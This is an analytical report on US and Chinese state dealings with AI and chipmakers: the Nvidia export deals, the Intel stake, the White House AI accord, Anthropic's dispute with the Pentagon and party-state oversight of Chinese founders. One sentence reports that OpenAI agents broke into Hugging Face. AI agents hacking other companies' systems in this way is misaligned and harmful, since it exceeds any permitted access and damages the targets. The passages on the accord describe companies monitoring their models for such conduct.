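Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American limits on exports to China, but the government restricted it anyway in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The administration reversed its policy three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), but Nvidia received its first licences only in August, after Huang met Trump. Trump then confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 chips sold in China. He said he had asked Huang for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down.

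The 15 per cent charge had a weak legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors later in August that officials expected at least 15 per cent but had not published a rule requiring it.

The arrangement probably raised little money. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, after Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them, so it would have owed the government about $7.5 million at 15 per cent. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, on which it would have owed about $59 million. These amounts owed are estimates, not records of payment.

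In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, this time in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January. Officials would review applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for domestic use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test each shipment.

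The testing requirement made the payment easier to defend legally. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia could otherwise ship them straight to China. The new arrangement required the chips to pass through the United States, where the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

The tariff's legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The importer pays the duty when the chips arrive, which avoids the wording of the constitutional ban on export taxes. A court might still question whether chips that leave again after testing threaten national security. Nvidia is in the best position to sue, but it has little reason to challenge the arrangement that makes its licences possible.

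Nvidia can afford the duty. It reported a gross margin of 75 per cent for the quarter to July 2026, so it kept $75 of every $100 in sales after production costs. If its Chinese sales have the same margin and it can't raise the price, a $25 duty would leave it with $50, and the government would take a third of the gross profit on sales it could have forbidden. Nvidia may also pass some of the duty on to its Chinese customers.

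In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, after Beijing issued its own import licences. According to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

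Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If it paid a 25 per cent duty on the full sale price, the US government collected about $600 million. The figure could be higher, because the duty is due when chips enter the United States, not when a customer accepts them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If Nvidia had brought all of them through the United States, and each was worth $25,000, the duty would be $3.75 billion.

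On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, but did not explain why (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Nvidia had persuaded the American president to allow the sales, but its customers also needed permission from the Chinese government, which wanted them to buy Chinese chips.

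### The federal stake in Intel

Intel, an American chipmaker that had fallen behind TSMC, gave the government shares instead of revenue. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his investments in Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House four days later. On 22 August Intel agreed to issue the government 433.3 million shares, a 9.9 per cent stake, for $8.9 billion. Trump said Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

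The government had already awarded Intel nearly all of this money, as grants for factories and a contract to make secure chips for the military. It bought the shares at $20.47 each when the market price was $24.80, so its stake was worth about $1.9 billion more than it paid. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received warrants to buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority control of its factories.

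Intel's shareholders lost part of their company for money they had mostly expected to receive anyway. They may still have gained, because a government that owns shares has a reason to help the company find customers. The following month, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. Huang said the administration had not been involved, so any political motive is only an inference.

### David Sacks and the order against state AI laws

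The technology industry got much of what it wanted without any visible payment. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report safety tests. Republicans had promised this in their July 2024 platform, months before most of the inauguration donations.

David Sacks kept many of his investments while he served as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments, including 449 in companies with ties to AI. White House ethics waivers allowed him to work on policies that could affect those investments. Sacks rejected the newspaper's conclusions and said he had followed the rules. The holdings and waivers are documented, but nobody has shown that a particular investment changed his advice.

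Trump's order of 11 December 2025 gave Sacks a formal role in the campaign against state AI laws. Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list state laws that the department considered burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked Sacks and another adviser to draft a federal law that would override many state laws but leave others, such as child-safety rules, in place.

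An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month despite the threat of a lawsuit. Investors and several large AI companies had campaigned for such federal action, but the link between their campaign and the order is an inference. The order would also have benefited Anthropic, which had opposed an earlier attempt in Congress to suspend state laws.

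Sacks has since left the post but leads the president's council of science advisers. The council will study AI risks for a new federal task force, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration created the task force after agreeing on safety commitments with the industry. On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and AMD's Lisa Su attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump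 ordered federal agencies that day to call AI "super intelligence", so the term in the accord's title just means AI.

The accord is one page long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control it asks each company to establish:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
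- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could later become law. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own evaluator and largely decide what to have examined. Earlier that month, Amodei had promised to embed outside evaluators inside Anthropic and Altman had said OpenAI would do the same, which is more than the accord calls for.

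Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Townhall's column defends the accord as faster than years of rulemaking, which is fair, but an agency's rule would also apply to companies that had not volunteered.

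On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public-interest groups as well as AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force has 120 days to make recommendations. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders help fund Leading the Future. Another, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates companies.

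Clayton's position is firmer than the accord's text. On 17 October he said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). The task force is considering whether to make companies report such incidents. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

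On 3 December officials met the six signatories and agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will carry out the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards in place and will "aim to" have their board committees meet. The White House announced no penalty for missing these dates.

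The accord has no penalties of its own, so its enforcement depends partly on personal rule. To put pressure on a company that ignored the accord, the government could delay an export licence or withhold a contract. But officials could do the same to a company that had merely annoyed the president.

### Trump's call to Nvidia's board

Huang resigned from Nvidia on 11 November 2026, after news reports about extramarital affairs, including one with a Chinese businesswoman whom some American officials suspected of spying. China denied that she was a spy. Huang had by then spent months lobbying Trump over chip sales. NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?* (2026) quotes a former official who said that some of Trump's security advisers "wanted to destroy the influence Jensen had over the president".

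Nvidia's chairman said on 17 November that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump publicly urged the directors to reconsider. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Trump telephoned a board meeting on 23 November to argue for Huang. The directors reinstated Huang the same day. Nvidia said that information from senior officials had made it confident that his return posed no security risk, and the White House confirmed that Trump was "totally involved". *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that administration officials had spent the weekend planning the effort.

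Trump said that the American economy needed Huang, and that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence that Huang had done anything unlawful (Business Today, *'Correct and proper decision'*). Federal investigations involving the company continued. There is no evidence that Huang paid for Trump's help.

Huang owns less than 4 per cent of Nvidia, and his shares carry no extra votes. Unlike Zuckerberg, he could not replace hostile directors, so he needed a powerful ally. Trump's support gave him some of the security that founders at other companies get from voting control, but he could lose that security if he fell out with Trump.

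Huang's access had not won him every decision. While Huang was away, the administration barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies thought the ban could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue in the next year, though Kress said strong demand elsewhere would prevent any loss. Trump also ordered action against suspected chip smugglers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly opposed the effort, and Trump consulted Musk before approving it, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*.

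### How much investors value political connections

Economists measure the value of connections with event studies, which examine how share prices react to political news. They first estimate how a share usually moves with the market. The abnormal return is the part of its movement that this relationship doesn't explain:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

Here R is the share's return, M is the market's return, and a and b come from an earlier period. If a is 0 and b is 1.2, a share should rise 1.2 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent. If it rises 4 per cent, the abnormal return is 2.8 per cent.

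In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), Raymond Fisman studied how Indonesian companies' share prices responded to rumours about President Suharto's health. When his health seemed to worsen, shares in companies closely connected to him fell more than others. Fisman estimated that connections could account for as much as a quarter of a company's value.

American results vary more. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (2016), studied the news in November 2008 that Timothy Geithner would become Treasury secretary. Financial companies with ties to him gained about 6 per cent relative to others by the end of the first full trading day, and about 12 per cent after ten days. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that investors expected officials to rely on familiar people during the crisis. But a 2012 study by Fisman and other colleagues found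 that companies' ties to Vice-President Dick Cheney were worth essentially nothing.

An election can raise or lower the value of connections to a president. *All the President's Friends* (2020), by Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang, found that share prices rose after company executives met officials in Barack Obama's White House. Companies with that access did worse than others when Trump won in 2016. Travers Barclay Child and colleagues found in *Surprise Election for Trump Connections* (2021) that companies with ties to Trump gained after the same election and later received more government contracts.

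None of these studies covers the AI deals made since 2025, and price changes after individual deals are hard to interpret. Intel's shares rose 5.5 per cent on the day the company announced the government's stake, perhaps because investors expected further help. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30 per cent when Huang returned, but investors may have been pleased to regain a successful manager as well as the president's ally.

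Event studies also can't easily distinguish a purchased favour from protection money. If investors expect a president to punish a company, its shares should rise when it pays him not to, even though its owners would have been better off without the threat.

### Who is using whom

If owners are buying policy, they should approach the government first, and those who give more should get more. If a president is extracting payments and loyalty, threats should come before payments, and he should be able to increase his demands. The administration says instead that its decisions help the United States grow and compete with China. If so, companies that gave nothing should get the same treatment as donors.

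The order against state AI laws fits the idea of owners buying policy better than extraction. Investors and companies wanted it, and Trump is not publicly known to have asked for payment. But Trump and Sacks already favoured light regulation, so the order may reflect a shared view more than a purchase. The permit rules for data centres fit the administration's explanation best. A July 2025 order offered faster federal approval to any project that met published criteria, so OpenAI's competitors could use it too.

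The lawsuit settlements look more like extraction. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg, and the companies paid more than the weak legal claims seemed to justify. Intel also gave up shares after a threat, although they went to the government, not to Trump. The administration can reasonably argue that taxpayers should own part of a chipmaker they finance, but that does not explain why Trump first demanded the chief executive's resignation.

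All three explanations fit part of the H200 deal. Huang lobbied for it, Trump raised the government's share from 15 to 25 per cent for a better chip, and officials argued that the deal would strengthen American technology. But the tariff is hard to justify on security grounds. A payment to the Treasury does not make the H200 safer if the chip would help China's military, and if it would not, the government has much less reason to restrict it. The payment makes more sense as a share of the rent the export restrictions created.

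Research on Trump's first term suggests how political favour can enter such decisions. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Veljko Fotak and colleagues, examined companies' requests for exemptions from his steel and aluminium tariffs. Companies that had supported Republican politicians were more likely to receive exemptions, and those that had supported Democrats were less likely. Officials could have sincerely believed in the tariffs and still granted exemptions more readily to their supporters.

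The accord is harder to classify because the companies promised little that they opposed and the government gave up no power to regulate them later. The administration's response to a signatory missing the deadlines of 31 December and 31 January would be better evidence. If it treats Anthropic and SpaceX alike, the accord will look more like a general policy and less like a test of loyalty.

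## How democratic governments have restrained or punished AI firms

Anthropic and SpaceX had quarrelled with the Trump administration before their leaders signed the accord. Elon Musk fell out with Trump in June 2025, and Trump threatened to cancel contracts with Musk's companies. In February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. Governments also use general laws to restrain AI companies through disclosure rules, investigations and fines.

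### How to recognise selective punishment

Four questions help to tell selective punishment from discipline under general law:

- **Prior law:** Did a law or published rule already cover the conduct when it took place?
- **Equal application:** Do other companies that behave in the same way get the same treatment?
- **Published reasons:** Did officials explain the decision when they made it, with evidence that others can check?
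- **Court review:** Can an independent court overturn the decision, and does the government obey the court?

Russia had both tax laws and courts when it broke up Yukos, so passing one test doesn't rule out abuse. A decision can also fail one for legitimate reasons, since regulators can't pursue every offender and officials sometimes have good reason to keep national security evidence secret. Selective punishment becomes the more likely explanation when a decision fails several tests.

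### The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin examined the government's records before writing the fullest account of the dispute, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company had obtained a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model already running on military systems.

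In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for use in warfare without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December to telephone the company in real time if they needed an exception.

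In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. If the Pentagon had enforced this rule only by refusing to buy Claude, it would have treated Anthropic like any other supplier that rejected the terms.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept and threatened it with two contradictory measures. He could designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work as a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that it was essential to national security.

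Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, in a social media post, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban covered Google, which has a Pentagon contract and a large stake in Anthropic.

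Michael finished the written justification, a four-page memorandum, on 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. In the memorandum, Michael described Anthropic as hostile and complained about its statements to the press. Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

### Why two courts reached different results

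The Pentagon had relied on two statutes that companies must challenge in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. No law allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

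Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute at issue, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. The government first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. After the company showed that it had no such access, officials then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are equally hard to inspect.

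In the other case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

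On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even without a bad motive. The question, it said, was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

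Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, argues that the military faces uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a reasonable concern for the Pentagon, since a commander would not want to discover during an operation that a model refuses an order. But it is a reason to buy a different model, not to make a company that sells trucks to the army stop using Claude in its accounts department.

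The majority's reading also makes unequal treatment easier. Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so an official could use the same argument to exclude almost any of them. A generally worded law can therefore still let the government choose which firm to target.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin's decision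 still protects companies that use Claude for other business.

The two sides still seem to disagree about what Anthropic's terms prohibit. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk because it would not allow battlefield management or weapons development. These limits are much broader than the two in Lin's account. CNBC also reported that the Pentagon had used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The phase-out period allowed some continued use, but relying on the model in a war is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was an urgent danger.

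The measures that Lin struck down fail the tests of prior law, equal application and published reasons. The remaining exclusion does better on these tests because it rests on an existing statute and survived review, though the government again gave its reasons only after the announcement. The government has obeyed Lin's orders, which makes the case very different from Yukos.

Anthropic's founders kept their votes and their fortunes. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but investors still paid $81.3 billion for its shares in November. The court helped protect those fortunes. Before Lin intervened, more than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it, and one partner had replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

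### Elon Musk's break with Trump

Musk left his government post at the end of May 2025 and attacked Trump's tax and spending bill a few days later. On 5 June Trump wrote that ending Musk's government subsidies and contracts would be the easiest way to save billions of dollars. Tesla's shares fell 14 per cent that day, and Bloomberg's estimate of Musk's fortune fell about $34 billion. Trump had not cited any offence or cancelled any contract. Anthropic could ask a court to overturn an order, but a court cannot overturn a threat that a president never carries out.

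Musk, in turn, threatened to retire SpaceX's Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to cancel. xAI still won its Pentagon contract that July. Officials did not have many alternatives to Dragon, whereas Hegseth later told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from.

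The bill did hurt Tesla by ending a tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of electric cars. The change passes the test of equal application, since buyers of other carmakers' models lost the credit too.

Musk announced a new political party in July but did not build one. He and Trump shook hands in public in September. In November Trump renominated Musk's ally Jared Isaacman to run NASA, after withdrawing the first nomination just before the quarrel. Musk then became the largest AI donor of the 2026 midterms. He kept his companies and contracts but stopped opposing Trump, so both men could regard the outcome as a success.

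### Investigations under general law

American regulators have sometimes limited a founder's control of a company even when the founder had no quarrel with the president. In 2018 Musk paid $20 million and gave up Tesla's chairmanship for three years to settle a securities case over his claim that he had funding to take the company private. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. It also made the company create an independent privacy committee on its board to end what the agency called Mark Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions, though he kept his shares and votes.

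Competition cases have threatened to break up some of the companies. The first Trump administration sued Google and Facebook (now Meta) in 2020, and the Biden administration continued both cases, which is good evidence that they were not one leader's vendetta. The courts refused to break up either company. In September 2025 a judge who had found Google to be an illegal monopolist declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, and Alphabet's shares rose by about 9 per cent the next day. In November another judge rejected the FTC's attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta.

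The FTC inquiry into AI companies and the Senate investigation of OpenAI, both from autumn 2026, are at a much earlier stage. The FTC can demand documents, but it has to bring a case or reach a settlement before a company pays anything. Senators can summon witnesses and propose laws, but can't impose fines. Neither inquiry can by itself take away an owner's shares or votes.

An FTC inquiry into the whole industry looks more like general discipline than an inquiry into one company would. But the agency is less independent than it was in 2019. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. That August a federal judge blocked its demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog and critic of Musk that was fighting his company X in court, because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

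### State and European AI laws

California has gone furthest among the states. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers of frontier models must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. So far the law's main result has been the published plans. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its plan when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied the accusation. AB 2013, which took effect the same day as SB 53, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block it, arguing that it exposes trade secrets.

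New York cannot yet enforce the RAISE Act's safety duties, which begin in January 2027. In the European Union, duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, order changes or take the model off the European market.

The table compares the maximum fines with Anthropic's sales, using the October 2026 rate of $81 billion a year.

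| Law | Enforceable from | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | About 6 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About 6 minutes, then 19 |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |

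Even the maximum European fine, about $2.4 billion for Anthropic, would barely affect the owners. If the company's value fell by that amount, a co-founder with 1.35 per cent of the shares would lose about $33 million from a stake worth $20 billion. An order to withdraw a model from Europe could cost far more, because the company would also lose customers.

European enforcement is slow, so four months without a large fine under the AI Act would be weak evidence of the Commission's intentions. The Commission opened a case against X under a different law in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. An owner's home government may also object to a fine. Later in December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law used against X, from entering the United States.

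These laws pass most of the tests easily. They set out duties in advance, apply to every company above a certain size and let companies appeal to courts. But they restrain what companies do with their models far more than they reduce anyone's fortune. Trump's quarrel with Musk cost Musk more in one afternoon than any of these fines could cost an owner. The laws also don't change founders' voting power.

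### Whether owners close to Trump are expendable

Hartwell and Olsen open their essay with the billionaires at Trump's second inauguration, in a passage reproduced in QOSHE's *The Disposable Oligarchs* (2026). In their subtitle, quoted by ZHAW, they predict that such people will "Come to Regret Their Bargains With Authoritarians". Dulani would instead see them as owners who have captured Washington.

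Musk's case supports part of their argument. His donations and his closeness to Trump did not protect him once he disagreed in public. But he was not disposable, since the government needed his rockets and Trump later took him back.

Anthropic had never been close to Trump, so it is a poor example of an expendable friend. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei blamed the company's treatment partly on its failure to support Trump. The case is better evidence that distance from a leader is dangerous, which gives other owners a reason to seek his favour. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Trump and Hegseth had decided which company would lose the work, although Dulani could cite OpenAI's deal as a gain for a rival owner.

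The Russian owners avoided attacking Putin over Yukos, but employees of OpenAI and Google and four technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the court docket. Hartwell and Olsen want business to help pull the country back towards democracy, according to the Humphrey School of Public Affairs' *Tricia Olsen Co-Authors Article on Oligarchs in Politics* (2026), and the briefs are a modest version of that. However, the employees signed only for themselves, and filing through a trade association exposes no single owner to a president's anger.

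Hartwell and Olsen's argument is strongest on what happens to new powers after the leader who first used them leaves office. Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties told the appeals court in October that its ruling would let "this and future administrations" punish any company that fell out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A Democratic president elected in 2028 could use the same reading of the 2018 law against SpaceX or OpenAI, so owners who did well under Trump have their own reason to hope that Anthropic wins.

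## Chinese AI founders under party-state oversight since 2023

Chinese founders cannot ask independent judges to restrain the government, as Anthropic could with the Pentagon, because the Communist Party directs both the courts and the government. The party also supervises private firms, and scholars call this system the party-state. The party-state's treatment of Jack Ma, a co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, showed other founders how much they could lose.

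### Jack Ma's fall and return

In 2020 Ma also controlled Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay and used it to arrange loans. Ant was about to raise about $37 billion in what would have been the world's largest stock market listing. On 24 October Ma told bankers and officials in Shanghai that Chinese lenders had a "pawnshop" mentality and that financial regulation held back innovation. Ten days later, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, as Gulf News' *Is Jack Ma back?* recounts.

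Regulators had reason to be concerned about Ant, which collected fees on its loans while its partners supplied about 98 per cent of the money. Draft rules of 2 November would have made online lenders supply at least 30 per cent of a joint loan, raising Ant's share of a 1,000 yuan loan from about 20 yuan to at least 300. Investors needed to know that before they bought shares. But regulators published the draft only after Ma's speech and three days before Ant's shares were due to start trading, so they may also have wanted to punish him.

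The crackdown soon reached e-commerce, ride-hailing, meal-delivery and gaming companies, according to Asian Review of Books' *From Click to Boom*. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, then about $2.75 billion, for abusing its dominance over merchants. Ma lost more in January 2023, when new voting arrangements cut his share of Ant's votes from more than half to about 6.2 per cent. A proposed share buyback that July valued Ant at $78.5 billion, a quarter of the value implied by the 2020 offer price.

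Ma kept a seat on the committee that proposes candidates for Alibaba's board. In February 2025 he attended a meeting where President Xi Jinping promised to protect the rights of private businesses. He reportedly bought more than HK$600 million of Alibaba shares in August 2026, when the company was raising money for data centres. *“平头哥”关键时刻，马云现身* (陈, 2026) reports that he visited engineers at T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, on 26 November. The leadership now wants private companies to invest in AI, and Ma's return may owe more to that than to anything he did. He has not regained control of Ant.

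### Mutual endangerment and party-state capitalism

In *Precarious Ties* (2023), Harvard Business School political scientist Meg Rithmire compares China with Malaysia and Suharto's Indonesia and describes two relations between business and authoritarian rulers. In mutual alignment, according to Georgetown University's summary, a regime organises its institutions or informal practices so that capitalists invest in growth. In mutual endangerment, corrupt dealings entangle the two sides so deeply that the fall of one would bring down the other. According to New Books Network's *Meg Rithmire, "Precarious Ties"*, she explains which relation prevails mainly by how far business and political elites trusted each other when the regime was formed and how the regime later liberalised finance.

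Rithmire thinks China resembles Indonesia, according to NCUSCR, an American organisation that promotes relations with China. Distrust leads owners to seek safety in shared illegality and to move assets abroad. Ant may be an example. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that investigators had found that investors linked to powerful political families held Ant shares through opaque funds. If so, stopping Ant's listing also stopped those families from profiting from it.

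In recent years the party has tried to discipline private business by helping to run companies, which Rithmire compares to Malaysian practice. She developed this point with Margaret Pearson and Kellee Tsai in *Party-state capitalism in China* (2021), which argues that the party now puts its own political survival ahead of development. Their *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022) identifies two signs of this change: the party has gained authority inside firms through corporate governance and state finance, and it draws political "red lines" that businesspeople must not cross. They limit the argument mainly to large companies in strategic sectors, a description that fits frontier AI.

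Public evidence of mutual endangerment among AI founders is scarce. Many of their companies are only a few years old, and the state has openly invested in some of them. The oversight measures look more like an attempt to force founders into alignment with the party-state.

### The instruments of oversight

The table shows which AI companies each instrument has touched and how good the evidence is.

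| Instrument | AI companies it has touched | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Baidu, Zhipu, MiniMax | Published rules and lists |
| Small state shareholding | ByteDance | Company records |
| Party committee | ByteDance | Founder's public letter |
| State investment funds | Zhipu, DeepSeek | Announcements for Zhipu, unnamed sources for DeepSeek |
| Guidance on foreign chips | ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Mostly unnamed sources |
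| Limits on travel | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Manus | Published rules since September 2026, unnamed sources on who is affected |
| Limits on American capital | Moonshot, StepFun, ByteDance | Unnamed sources |

The registration requirement comes from rules for generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers a model to the Chinese public must respect "core socialist values" and, if the service could shape public opinion, pass a security assessment. Under a technical standard of February 2024, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions and samples the model's answers, at least 90 per cent of which must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and answer at least 95 per cent of a set of permissible ones. Some of the permissible questions are about Chinese politics, so a company can't pass by making the model avoid politics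 altogether.

Applicants must also document where their training data came from, which goes further than Chinese censors' usual review of finished films and books. An analysis in Lawfare argues that the system works by keeping non-compliant firms out of the market rather than by rewarding compliant ones. Many services still qualify, with 346 registered by March 2025, and the system mainly excludes foreign models.

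Small state shareholdings, often called golden shares, give officials a position inside the company and, if they carry a veto, the power to block decisions. In 2016 the party newspaper People's Daily bought 1 per cent of a Beijing internet firm and appointed a director who could veto content. In 2021 a fund co-managed by the internet regulator took a 1 per cent stake and a board seat in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot.

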